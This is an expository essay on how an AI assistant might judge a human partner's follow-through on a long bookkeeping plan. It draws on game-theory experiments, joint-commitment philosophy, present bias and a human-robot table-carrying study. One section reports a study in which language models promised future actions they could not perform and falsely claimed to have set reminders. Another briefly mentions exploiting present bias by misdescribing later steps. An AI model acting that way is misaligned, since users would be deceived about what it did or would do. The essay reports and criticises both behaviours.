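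Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies best fitted people's choices. Constant defection accounted for 40% of participants without chat and 2% to 6% with it. In stag hunt terms, a large group had moved from the safe option to the joint plan. The estimates can't show exactly which cooperative strategy replaced constant defection, because most cooperative strategies lead to the same choices until somebody defects.

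One weakness is that the main comparison is between students at different universities. The sessions without chat took place in Birmingham, while the other sessions with GPT-5.2 took place in Lancaster. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, especially as earlier experiments with human partners found effects at least as large, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The comparison between one chat and many does not have this problem, since both groups were in Lancaster. Anwar and Georgalos think further conversation added little because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so there was almost no breakdown in cooperation to repair. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people played one another for the same payoffs and cooperation was 26% without chat, 79% with one chat and 90% with chat before every round.

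In that earlier experiment, however, random errors reversed one action in ten, so players had accidental failures to explain to each other, as an owner does when she misses a week. Regular contact may help the bookkeeping project more than the result with GPT-5.2 suggests.

When cooperation with GPT-5.2 broke down, the person usually defected first. Without chat, at least one defection occurred in 64% of matches, and the person defected first in 99.6% of those. The corresponding figures were 27% and 81.5% after a single chat, and 32% and 95% with chat before every round. The assistant can control whether it keeps its own side of an agreement, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the person will keep hers.

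### Whose promises the figures describe

Anwar and Georgalos report that promises to cooperate were kept in 94% to 98% of cases, while threats to punish a defection were carried out in only 50%. Both figures combine statements by people with statements by GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 made nearly all of them, though they present the result as a finding about the participants.

The promises were conditional, roughly "I'll cooperate if you do". GPT-5.2 made about 418 of the 441 promises counted in chats before a match, and about 510 of 520 when there was chat before every round. Of the 108 threats tested by a partner's defection, at most 14 could have come from people. The figures therefore show mainly that GPT-5.2 kept its word when its partner cooperated, and often didn't carry out its threats against a partner who defected.

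There is less evidence on people alone. When they could chat with GPT-5.2 before every round, participants stated a rule for their own play only 26 times, and their next choice matched it 22 times (85%). In the human pairs, 421 messages contained a commitment of some kind. The sender cooperated in the next decision after 85% of these messages and after 78% of messages with no commitment, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

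Taken at face value, these numbers imply that a promise is weak evidence about the individual who makes it. A commitment preceded about 47% of the cooperative choices and 37% of the defections, so it multiplies the odds of cooperation by roughly 1.3. If the assistant had put the owner's chance of follow-through at 60%, her promise would raise it to 66%. That is above the 62% threshold, but the ratio is too uncertain to be sure her chance is that high.

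One conversation may have had such a large effect because talking can make everyone more cooperative, even when it doesn't reveal who is reliable. If almost every owner says yes when asked, an agent can't tell from the answer who will finish.

The conversation may also have worked mainly because of what GPT-5.2 said. Before a match, 97.5% of its messages contained a commitment, compared with 39% of people's messages. People still cooperated in 84% of rounds, so many of them must have done so without promising anything. The experiment did not test the two sides' messages separately, but it suggests that the assistant should tell the owner plainly what it will do each week, as well as asking what she will do.

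### Why people keep their word

*Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2016) discusses possible motives for honouring an agreement, including a dislike of lying, respect for a social norm, and guilt about disappointing someone whose expectations the agreement has raised.

A simple model of the first motive subtracts a fixed amount, *l*, from the payoff of anyone who breaks a promise. If the owner has promised to carry out the joint plan, playing safe is worth *l* less to her whatever the assistant does, so the confidence she needs in the assistant falls from 40/65 to (40 − *l*)/65. If *l* is 10, she needs to be only 46% confident in it instead of 62%.

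Guilt depends on what the other side expects and stands to lose. Karpus and colleagues, whom Anwar and Georgalos cite, found that people feel less guilt about exploiting an AI than a person, so the owner may feel less bound by a promise to software.

In a stag hunt, a player whose partner believes their promise also has a self-interested reason to keep it. Charness ran a control experiment that helps to separate this motive from honesty. Players sent the same kind of written message before a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, in which they always earned more by breaking a promise to cooperate. They promised to cooperate 79% of the time and kept about 10% of those promises, whereas people from the same university had kept 94% of their promises in the stag hunts.

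The contrast suggests that agreements helped in the stag hunts mainly by making expectations clearer. This explanation also fits the results with GPT-5.2, where the prospect of further rounds had turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt before anyone spoke. This is encouraging for an assistant, which doesn't need the owner to feel guilty towards it so long as she wants the new system and believes it will arrive. Honesty still has some effect, as Dufwenberg and colleagues cite several experiments in which people kept agreements they could have broken at a profit, even when they were anonymous and would not meet again.

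Dufwenberg and colleagues add that honest people may find it hard to resist temptation. In their model, the difficulty grows with how much a person could gain by breaking the agreement. Someone who means to keep every promise may therefore turn down an informal agreement that they would accept as a binding contract, because the contract removes the temptation. They compared four models of how people strike such deals, and the one that performed best included this difficulty.

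According to the bookkeeping table, an owner gains nothing by stopping while her assistant is working, but the table leaves out what a free evening is worth to her in week six. If she declines the plan because she expects to want such evenings free, she is forecasting honestly, and the assistant should not try to change her mind.

### Promises that have to last for months

Charness's players made their choice soon after sending or reading a message, and Anwar and Georgalos's sessions took less than 40 minutes on average. Very little could happen in that time to change anyone's mind. Chen and Houser (2015), in *Broken Contracts and Hidden Partnerships*, studied what happens when something does change people's minds.

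In their game, two partners earn $10 each if the second stays loyal to the first. The second can instead bring in a new partner, and earns $20 if the newcomer cooperates. If the newcomer takes everything, both original partners get nothing. In one version, the second player could promise loyalty, and then the newcomer got a chance, unexpected by all three, to promise cooperation.

Players overwhelmingly kept their promises when they learned nothing new between promising and deciding. They were significantly more likely to break a promise after news that made loyalty look less valuable by comparison.

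The fixed-cost model shows why this might happen. A player who has promised nothing should take on the newcomer if the chance of cooperation is above 50%. If breaking a promise feels like losing $2.64, an estimate Chen and Houser take from earlier research, a player who has made one should break it for the newcomer only if that chance is above 63%. This can only be part of the explanation, because Chen and Houser found that none of the models they examined could fully explain their data.

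An owner will get plenty of news in twelve weeks, such as winning a large client or finding the old spreadsheets less troublesome than she had feared. Chen and Houser also found that people kept commitments less often when more things had to happen before the agreement could be fulfilled. So an owner is probably less likely to follow through on a plan that also needs the accountant's approval and the bank's cooperation than on one that needs only her receipts.

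After a single chat with GPT-5.2, the person was the first to defect in about 22% of matches, and matches lasted just over four rounds on average. At the same rate per step, only about half of people would get through twelve steps without defecting. This doesn't predict what the owner will do, since the owner gains nothing by missing a week and can usually make it up later. But the 84% cooperation rate is for individual rounds, so an assistant that used it as the chance of finishing the whole plan would be far too confident.

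The assistant will also be able to compare the owner's promise with what she does. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports that players in three simple games coordinated better when they could exchange messages, and also when they could see what their opponents had done in the previous round, though neither method was close to perfect. The promise may be all the assistant has in the first week, but by week four, three deliveries of receipts, or three excuses, should count for more than the promise.

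If the developer has records of other owners who agreed to similar plans, the share who finished is a better starting estimate than any of these laboratory rates. That share already includes any effect of agreeing, so the assistant should not raise its estimate further because this owner also agreed.

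## Shared commitments and why people abandon them

Suppose the owner agrees to the twelve-week replacement, sends her receipts for six weeks, then stops answering in week seven without cancelling anything. She may be having a bad month, she may have decided that the new system isn't worth the trouble, or she may think it can't be ready before her tax deadline. The assistant has to work out whether the plan is still on and what, if anything, she still owes it.

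The answer depends on what kind of commitment the two of them made when she said yes. A shared commitment is an agreement or mutual understanding that each partner will do their part, and neither may drop it without notice. Two philosophers and a group of computer scientists have analysed this idea in different ways, and they disagree about week seven.

### Three accounts of what the partners share

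In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (2009) argues that people who intend to do something together are jointly committed to it. Each has openly expressed a readiness to commit them all, and everyone knows this. Because they created the commitment together, they can cancel it only together. In one of her examples, Queenie and Rom are walking to town to shop when Queenie announces that she is going no further. Rom will think that she can't just decide that, though he would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded. For Gilbert, each owes the other the actions the plan requires. Rom therefore has the standing to complain, even if Queenie is so sensitive that complaining would be wrong.

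By this account, the owner is still committed in week seven, whatever she has privately decided. Gilbert accepts this consequence and illustrates it with two hikers, Ned and Olive, who plan to climb to the top of a hill. Ned soon realises the climb will be too much for him and silently decides to stop halfway. When somebody asks how far they are going, Olive says they intend to reach the top, and Gilbert thinks she is right about what the pair intend. She would still be right if she had secretly given up too. So a joint commitment can remain in force when neither partner means to carry it out. An assistant that treated the agreement as a forecast would confuse what the owner owes with what she is likely to do.

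Michael Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, instead builds shared intentions out of the plans of individuals. Suppose two people intend to travel to Boston together. He gives five conditions that are enough for a shared intention, though he doesn't claim that every case must meet them:

1. Each intends that they make the trip together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's own intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of the car.
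3. Each intends that their detailed plans will fit together and that they will respond to each other along the way.
4. Other things equal, each will keep the intention if the other does, and only then.
5. All this is largely out in the open.

The fourth condition fits a stag hunt well, since one of Bratman's reasons for it is that neither person can succeed alone. It also leads to a different conclusion about week seven. If the owner has privately dropped the plan, the interlocking intentions no longer exist, and the assistant is merely mistaken in thinking that the two still share an intention. If she is very busy but still means to send the receipts, the shared intention survives. Whether it survives depends on her state of mind, which the assistant also needs to know to estimate how likely she is to follow through.

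Gilbert and Bratman disagree mainly about obligation. Bratman accepts that partners often have obligations to each other because they have made promises or encouraged each other to rely on them, but he denies that these obligations make an activity shared. He imagines a string quartet whose members insist that they have no obligations to one another but can still play together. Gilbert had already answered a similar example, in which two duet singers each reserve the right to change their mind. She thinks they have added a side agreement that lets them proceed as if they owed each other nothing. *Intuitions about joint commitment* attributes part of this dispute to conflicting intuitions about whether one partner can withdraw without the other's agreement.

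The dispute matters less in the bookkeeping case, because the owner is in charge. Gilbert sets aside cases in which one party has authority over the other, and she allows partners to agree in advance that one of them may stop at any time. Someone who hires a bookkeeper, human or software, usually has that freedom. So the owner can probably end the plan on her own under either account, but she should tell the assistant that she has.

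A third account, developed by computer scientists, centres on this duty to tell. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes two drivers, A and B, who set off in convoy, with A leading until B knows the way home. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) uses a similar example. If each driver merely intends to do their part as long as the other does, nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off when he realises that he doesn't know where B lives. The convoy can break up even when both drivers are considerate. B may see A make an unexpected turn and conclude that A can no longer lead, or A may see B pull over with engine trouble and conclude that B now knows the way.

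Levesque and colleagues propose that the drivers need a "joint persistent goal". Both believe that the goal is not yet achieved, both want it, and both know this about each other. Each must then keep wanting the goal or try to tell the other that it has been achieved, has become impossible or has lost its original reason. This obligation lasts until both know that one of these has happened. A partner who privately discovers that the goal is impossible stops pursuing it but takes on a new goal of telling the other. In lecture slides on teamwork, Stone gives a version in which the same duty applies to a partner who comes to think the goal irrelevant, such as an owner who has lost interest.

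In week seven, then, an owner who has given up no longer shares the goal, but she still has a duty to say so. The assistant should carry on until she tells it, because suspicion alone doesn't release it. Levesque and colleagues defend this persistence by arguing that a partner working on a hopeless goal can count on being told, and that a team would dissolve if its members quit at the first doubt.

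This defence assumes that partners can always get the news to each other eventually, which isn't true when an owner goes quiet. An assistant that followed the rule literally could keep building until week twelve for somebody who left in week seven. In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues suggest making the commitment conditional on something such as an expiry date. The owner and the assistant could agree at the start that the plan ends after two weeks without a reply and a final message from the assistant. If the owner understood those terms, both will know that the plan is over without her having to write. Levesque and colleagues' requirement of mutual knowledge may be a little too strong in any case, since Friedenberg and Halpern's *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* shows by example that people can act jointly without it.

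### What her silence can mean

The three accounts help to separate four situations that look the same to the assistant in week seven.

| Situation | Example | What she still owes | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | She missed the receipts during a busy week | Her part of the plan | Ask again and make it easy to catch up |
| Justified change of mind | She is selling the firm | Notice | Stop, and leave the records usable |
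| Release by agreement | The two silent weeks have passed | Nothing | Return to the spreadsheets |
| Unexplained abandonment | Nothing has changed, but she has stopped for good | Notice, and perhaps an explanation | Ask her directly whether to stop |

The second and fourth rows are the hardest to tell apart from outside. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) contrasts a person who joins a gym and then breaks a leg with people who give up although their circumstances are much the same as when they made the plan. The paper focuses on the second group because their behaviour is hard to reconcile with ordinary rational choice, under which a plan that was worth starting should be worth finishing if nothing has changed.

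The reason an owner abandons the plan hardly matters for the break-even calculation, though. Whether the owner sells the firm or gets bored, the records are left split between two systems, so the assistant has to count both cases when it estimates the chance of follow-through. It should not count lapses, because then it would underestimate owners who are often late but always return.

### When the AI cannot keep its side

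An AI partner can fail in a way that the three accounts had little reason to consider. Suppose the assistant tells the owner, "I'll check in with you every Monday." If it is an ordinary chatbot that runs only when she writes to it, it cannot start that conversation. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or setup can carry out. Unlike a broken promise, it is already impossible to keep when the agent makes it, so anyone who knows how the agent is set up can detect it immediately.

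An empty commitment would be especially damaging in week seven. If the assistant runs only when the owner messages it, it stops when she goes quiet. It can't notice that she is late, remind her or ask whether she has changed her mind, so a one-week lapse could end the project without either of them deciding to end it.

Tang and colleagues tested how often models make such promises. They wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as reminding the user to pay rent or telling them when a process finishes, and gave them to four small open-weight models (8 to 14 billion parameters). When the models had no tools and no information about their own setup, 45.9% of their replies failed. In 37.2% of replies the model made an empty commitment, and in 8.7% it falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder.

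The exact rate is uncertain. The replies were judged by another AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which flagged too many as failures compared with human judges. If every such disagreement counts as a false alarm, the rate is still at least 31.5%. The researchers also wrote about half of the requests from templates, and these led to more failures than requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, where the failure rate was 26.2%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model than the one tested, had a failure rate of only 4.4% when judging its own replies. Its rate was lower mostly because it admitted what it couldn't do.

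Giving the small models a scheduler cut the failure rate to 14.8%, but it created a new kind of failure, in which a model promised a reminder and never set one. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed the scheduler, excluding replies that were asking for more details. Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies. The table shows how each changed the results, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with a scheduler |
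|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what it can do after its reply | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct it to use the right tool or say it can't help | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite the faulty ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it only removes the promise from the reply. The owner learns that no reminder is coming, which is better than a false assurance but doesn't help her submit her receipts. For a twelve-week plan, a developer would do better to schedule the weekly message in ordinary software, so it goes out whether or not the model arranges it.

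More broadly, many systems have no place to record what the two sides have agreed. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that connecting agents to tools does not establish which commitments they share with people, or how a plan should change when somebody can't do their part. They suggest keeping a record of responsibilities and outstanding commitments alongside the record of the work. In the bookkeeping case, that record would include the owner's weekly deliveries, the assistant's promises and the terms on which the plan ends.

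### Why people drop plans they meant to keep

Economists attribute much otherwise unexplained abandonment to present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Kleinberg and Oren begin with a story the economist George Akerlof told about his own procrastination. He had to post a package, and each day of delay had a small drawback, so the best plan was to send it at once. But sending it was a chore, and each day the chore seemed worse than waiting until tomorrow, so he put it off for months.

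Kleinberg and Oren turned such stories into a general model. They draw a project as a network in which points are stages of progress and arrows are steps, each with a cost. At every point, the person adds up the costs of each route to the end, counting the next step in full but multiplying the costs of all later steps by β (beta), a number between 0 and 1. The final reward is also multiplied by β. The person takes the route with the lowest total if the reward seems to justify it, and otherwise gives up. After each step the person recalculates, without having foreseen that their view would change.

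Their smallest example has two steps, costing 1 and 4, and a reward of 7. The total cost is 5, so the project is worth doing. Suppose β is ½. At the start, the person feels a cost of 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 and a reward of ½ × 7 = 3.5, so they begin. After the first step, they quit, because the second step is now in the present and feels like the full 4, while the reward still feels like 3.5.

In the bookkeeping project, the first step might be to send this month's receipts, and the second to sort out three years of unexplained payments. An owner could sincerely agree to both and still stop at the second, even though, by her own standards, she would have been better off finishing.

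A total cost of 5 can lead to quite different results depending on how the assistant arranges it. In each row below, the reward feels like 3.5 throughout.

| Costs of the steps | How the remaining cost feels at each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 4 | 3, then 4 | Starts and gives up |
| 4, then 1 | 4.5 | Never starts |
| 1.75, then 3.25 | 3.4, then 3.25 | Finishes |
| 1, then 2, then 2 | 3, then 3, then 2 | Finishes |

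Moving a little of the work earlier, or splitting the large step in two, is enough to get the owner to finish the project. If the hard part comes first, she never starts, which is a loss for the firm, but a smaller one than a half-finished system. The original order is the worst of the four because its easy beginning draws her into a plan she will not complete.

Being free to choose when to do the work can also lead people to abandon it. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with two projects to finish by the end of a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing is worth 16, and β is again ½. At the start of the second week, doing one project now and one later feels like 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both until the last week feels like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits. In the last week, the two projects take 9 units of effort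 and the reward feels like 8, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires the first project by the end of the second week, she does it, does the other a week later, and passes. An owner who may send her receipts "whenever convenient" is in the student's position, and a two-month pile of receipts may make her give up.

People differ in how strongly they favour the present. Kleinberg and Oren work out the best way to divide a single task when β is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a population. If the task takes *c* units of effort, the reward is *r* and there are *k* steps, the share of people who finish is (1 − *c*/*r*)^(1/*k*). With an effort of 5 and a reward of 7, 29% finish when there is one step, 53% when there are two and 66% when there are three. Under the original split of 1 and then 4, two thirds of people would start and only 43% would finish, so nearly a quarter would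 do the first step for nothing. With the best division nobody wastes effort, because anyone willing to take the first step is also willing to take the rest. The even spread is a mathematical convenience, so an assistant shouldn't use these percentages as estimates for real owners.

The model uses no data, and its people are more predictable than real ones. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) surveys later extensions in which people know about their bias and plan around it, or keep going because of what they have already put in. In another extension, the strength of the bias varies at random from step to step, which seems closest to an owner with good weeks and bad weeks.

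There are also limits on how an assistant should use the model. Kleinberg and Oren found projects that a person finishes only because they at first expect to take an attractive route that they never take. An assistant could exploit this by describing the later steps as more appealing than they are, but that would deceive the person it works for. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) studies a principal who removes some of an agent's options so that the agent completes certain tasks. In the bookkeeping case the owner has that authority, so the assistant can suggest a deadline for each batch of receipts, but she should set it.

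### How small weekly risks add up

Present bias is one of many reasons why intentions fail. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016), a review by Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb, estimated that people act on their intentions about half the time. Their earlier meta-analysis, *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), combined 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. An assistant that persuades the owner to want the new system more should therefore expect a smaller change in what she does. Much of this research concerns topics such as exercise and health, so the figures are only a rough guide to bookkeeping.

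The assistant needs to assess the risk of a long plan week by week. If the owner has a 95% chance of not giving up in any given week, her chance of completing all twelve weeks is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%, which is below the 62% break-even probability. To break even, she needs a weekly chance of slightly more than 96%.

The plan may also take longer than expected. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56, and only about 30% finished by the date they predicted. If the bookkeeping project overran in the same proportion, it would take about 20 weeks.

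| Chance of getting through each week | Chance of finishing in 12 weeks | Chance of finishing in 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 12% |
| 95% | 54% | 36% |
| 96% | 61% | 44% |
| 97% | 69% | 54% |
| 98% | 78% | 67% |
| 99% | 89% | 82% |

An owner who has a 97% chance of continuing each week has only about a 54% chance of lasting all 20 weeks, which is not enough to rely on. Delay hurts the project because the owner gets the new system later and has more time to give up before it arrives.

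These figures assume that the weeks are independent, so the risk stays the same whatever has happened before, but this may not be true. Suppose half of all owners have a 99% chance of continuing each week and the other half have a 91% chance. The average is still 95%, but about 60% of owners would finish, compared with 54% if all were alike. The less reliable owners tend to leave early, so those who remain are more reliable than the average suggests.

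Other departures from independence make the plan more fragile. A week of missing receipts leaves more to do the following week, so one bad week can lead to another. The difficulty may also be concentrated in a single step. The person in Kleinberg and Oren's two-step example is certain to take the first step and certain to refuse the second, so taking the first is no evidence that the person will finish. Similarly, if the owner's hardest task comes in week nine, eight punctual deliveries are weaker evidence than they seem that the owner will complete it.

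The owner's chance of finishing also depends on how often a missed delivery leads her to give up for good. Suppose she misses her delivery in 15% of weeks and gives up after one in three of those misses. Her weekly risk of abandonment is then 5%, and her chance of finishing is 54%. If better reminders meant that she missed just as many deliveries but gave up after only one miss in four, her weekly risk would fall to 3.75% and her chance of finishing would rise to 63%, just above the threshold.

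### Whether a partner's effort makes people persist

An assistant might also make its owner less likely to abandon a plan by letting them see how much work it is doing. The philosopher John Michael and his colleagues have studied whether people stay with a dull task longer when their partner seems to have worked hard on it. In *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, Michael and Salice (2016) proposed designing robots that give people a sense of commitment, and later experiments tested the idea.

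In *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, Székely, Powell and colleagues had people play a computer game in which two players steer a snake towards apples, one controlling left and right and the other up and down. Participants believed that their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot in Italy, and watched videos of it practising. Before each round, the robot supposedly had to unlock the game by deciphering either a short, easy string of distorted characters or a long, hard one. The apples, which earned participants nothing, then appeared more and more slowly, and the participant decided when to stop.

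The 26 participants in the analysis played for an average of 83.5 seconds after the robot had apparently worked hard and 74 seconds after it had an easy task, a 13% increase and a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.54). The true effect could be larger or smaller, partly because the researchers excluded six people who had not completed enough rounds within the one-hour limit. They set that limit because some people persist for so long that they finish only a few rounds, so the exclusions may have removed some of the most persistent players.

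Participants were in fact playing with a simple program. That matters because *Investing in Commitment* (Székely and Michael, 2018) had used the same game and found the effect when people thought their partner was human, but not when they knew it was an algorithm. The owner knows that her assistant is software, and it has no body to make it seem humanlike. On this evidence, she may be unmoved by how hard it appears to work. The comparison is between separate experiments, though, and people's feelings about software may have changed since language models began to hold conversations.

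Chennells and Michael (2018), in *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity*, made the task tiring as well as dull. Their 27 participants repeatedly pressed a key to collect coins, whose value they shared with a supposed partner. When the partner had apparently done a harder task first, people collected more coins, pressed the key more often and kept going for longer. These increases ranged from 12% to 18%.

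A more recent study, *True grit?* by Székely, McEllin and colleagues, found weaker evidence. It tested whether a partner's effort makes people concentrate harder, measured by how much people slowed down after a mistake. Neither preregistered comparison showed a significant difference. An unplanned analysis did find one, but it was very small. With only 29 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it measured attention, not how long people persist. It leaves open how a partner's effort would keep people going.

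Even if the effect carried over to real work, it might not be enough. Suppose seeing the assistant's effort cut the owner's weekly risk of giving up by 13%, from 5% to about 4.4%. Her chance of finishing would rise from 54% to roughly 59%, still below the break-even point. Nobody has shown that people who play a game for a few extra seconds would also stay with a project for extra weeks. An effect that came from novelty or politeness could well wear off by week seven.

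Adapting to the partner may be a more useful kind of effort. In *The fruits of our labour*, people drummed with partners who either matched their timing or didn't, then pressed a key repeatedly to charge batteries for them. They pressed about 17% more for the partner who had adapted. The difference was larger when they thought the other partner could have adapted but hadn't bothered. *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment to an Interactive Teaching Task*, by Vignolo, Powell and colleagues, extended the idea to people and an iCub robot that taught each other new skills.

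The researchers invented the partner's effort in the games with the snake and the coins, but an assistant doesn't need to pretend that its work is hard. It can show the owner which accounts it has already moved and what her last batch of receipts made possible, and it can ask for the next batch on a day when she is usually free. This gives her accurate information about the plan and makes her step easier, so it would be worth doing even if she felt no commitment to the software.

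## Planning when the partner's reliability is unknown

To use the 62% threshold, the assistant needs to estimate how reliable a particular owner is. It can start from how similar owners have behaved, revise the estimate each time she completes or misses a step, and choose the option with the higher expected payoff. If the answer is likely to be worth the interruption, it can also ask her.

### Forming and revising a belief

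Suppose a developer's records show two kinds of owner in equal numbers. Steady owners finish 90% of the replacements they start, and erratic owners finish 30%. These figures give the assistant its prior, which is what it assumes about a new owner before seeing how she behaves. Her chance of follow-through is the average of the two rates, 60%. At that chance, the replacement is worth 62 and the repair 63, so the assistant should repair the spreadsheets, although the difference is small.

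Suppose the assistant has been sending her small weekly requests as part of ordinary bookkeeping. Steady owners answer 90% of these on time, and erratic owners 60%. The assistant can update the odds that she is steady using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence. It multiplies the odds by the probability of her response if she is steady, divided by its probability if she is erratic. An on-time answer therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and a late one by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

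| What the assistant has seen | Chance that she is steady | Chance of follow-through | Replacement is worth | Repair is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 60% | 62.0 | 63.0 |
| One prompt answer | 60% | 66% | 66.2 | 63.3 |
| Three prompt answers | 77% | 76% | 73.4 | 63.8 |
| One late answer | 20% | 42% | 49.4 | 62.1 |
| Three prompt answers and one late | 46% | 57% | 60.2 | 62.9 |

One late answer outweighs three prompt ones here because steady owners are rarely late. If they were late 20% of the time, the record in the last row would narrowly favour the replacement. So the assistant needs to know how often both steady and unreliable owners are late.

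The multiplication also treats each answer as separate evidence. Three late answers during one family illness are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and an assistant that counted them separately would conclude too quickly that she is unreliable.

### Why the share of steps kept can mislead

The share of steps an owner completes on time can be a poor estimate of her chance of finishing the plan. An owner who sends her receipts late in a quarter of all weeks but always catches up has a 75% on-time record and is certain to finish. Another owner is never late but has a 5% chance each week of giving up for good. Her record is perfect until she stops, but her chance of finishing a 12-week plan is only 54%.

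An assistant that compared their records would choose the wrong partner. It would do even worse if it treated 75% as the first owner's weekly chance of continuing, because that compounds to 3% over twelve weeks.

The assistant should instead track how often she misses a delivery and how often a miss ends the project. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that similar owners miss their delivery in 15% of weeks and give up after a third of their misses. The assistant can give their record a limited weight by treating it as 20 weeks of watching her, with three missed deliveries, one of which ended the project. Suppose she then misses two deliveries during ten weeks of a smaller job and makes up both.

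Adding the real weeks to the imaginary ones gives five misses in 30 weeks, one of which ended a project. Her estimated rate of missing has risen from 15% to 17%, but the share of misses that end a project has fallen from 33% to 20%. Her weekly risk of abandoning the project therefore falls from 5% to about 3.3%, and her chance of finishing twelve weeks rises from 54% to 67%. Averaging over all the rates she might have, instead of using the mean rates, would put both chances of finishing a few points higher.

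When a week passes with no receipts, the agent should still lower its estimate of her chance of finishing, because she may never make up the miss. It should raise the estimate again if she catches up.

### A robot that tests whether its partner will switch

Researchers were building machines that reason this way well before language models could hold a conversation. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa extended work they had published a year earlier on a person and a robot, HERB, carrying a table out of a room. The pair can turn the table so that HERB faces either toward the door or away from it. Facing the door is better because it gives HERB's forward-facing sensor a clear view, but a person who doesn't know about the sensor may prefer the other way. If the two push in different directions, the table doesn't move.

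This task is closer to Hi-Lo than to a stag hunt, since neither partner can do anything alone. HERB doesn't know whether the person will switch to the better way of doing it. If HERB insists and the person won't switch, the pair make no progress and the person may stop trusting it. If HERB gives in at once, they settle for the worse way even when the person would have been happy to change.

The bounded-memory adaptation model describes the person with a few variables:

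- A *mode* is a way of doing the task, here turning the table in one direction or the other. The person follows one mode and sees the robot following another.
- *Adaptability*, written α (alpha), is the probability that the person switches to the robot's mode at the next step. Someone with an α of 0 never switches, and someone with an α of 1 switches at once.
- The *history length*, k, is the number of recent steps that the person takes into account. In the main experiment it was three.

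HERB cannot observe α, so it starts by assigning equal probability to five possible values. A person with a low α is more likely to refuse, so each refusal shifts probability towards the lower values. The next table shows this update without the model's small allowance for random moves.

| What the person does | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
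| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Refuses once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Refuses twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| Switches at the first chance | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

The robot then has to decide when to stop pressing. Suppose the better way is worth 20, the other way is worth 15, and each step of pushing against each other subtracts 2. Pressing for one more step, then giving in if the partner refuses, is worth 20α + 13(1 − α) on average. This is more than the 15 from giving in immediately when α is above about 29%. HERB should therefore press at the start, when its average estimate of α is 50%, and yield after one refusal, when the estimate is 25%.

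These payoffs are invented, and the real planner looks more than one step ahead. Nikolaidis and colleagues treated the task as a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the robot can see some things (here, the table's angle and the last three moves) but has to infer others (α). The 734 visible states and five values of α gave 3,670 combinations. A program worked out in advance what HERB should do for each visible state and each belief about α, taking into account both progress with the table and what each move would reveal about the person. Later rewards counted for less, so a stalemate reduced the total reward.

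They tested the method online with 69 people, who chose moves by clicking buttons and watched videos of the result. All of them had first said they preferred the worse way of carrying the table. With the adaptive robot, 57% ended up using the better way, compared with 26% with a robot that had learned each person's preference by swapping roles with them. These two groups had only 46 people in total, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. A third robot never gave way, so everybody who worked with it had to switch, but people rated it less trustworthy than the adaptive one (p = 0.048, barely below the usual cut-off). Their satisfaction with the work did not differ significantly.

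A pilot with 30 people showed why the robot needs some memory. When it looked back only one step (k = 1), the two partners kept swapping directions in 23% of cases, like pedestrians who both step aside the same way. When a person returned to their original preference, the robot mistook this for a concession. A bookkeeping assistant that judged an owner only by last week's delivery could likewise be misled by one batch of receipts sent after a reminder.

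Giving way also led some people to expect the robot to do so again. In a repeat study with 43 people, those who had held out trusted the robot more afterwards, yet only 13% of them switched the second time. In another study, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to adapt in the first task, 79% refused again, and some gave that expectation as their reason. Only half of those who had adapted in the first task did so in the hallway, so adapting once was weak evidence that a person would adapt in the next task.

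Similarly, if an assistant guesses at old payments whenever the owner is late with her receipts, she may reasonably conclude that her part doesn't matter much.

Switching to HERB's way takes only a few seconds, though, so a person who adapts that readily may still fail to follow through on a longer plan. HERB also loses little by yielding, because the table still gets out of the room. If the assistant presses for the replacement and yields in week six, it leaves the records split between two systems. It should therefore do most of its testing before the major work begins.

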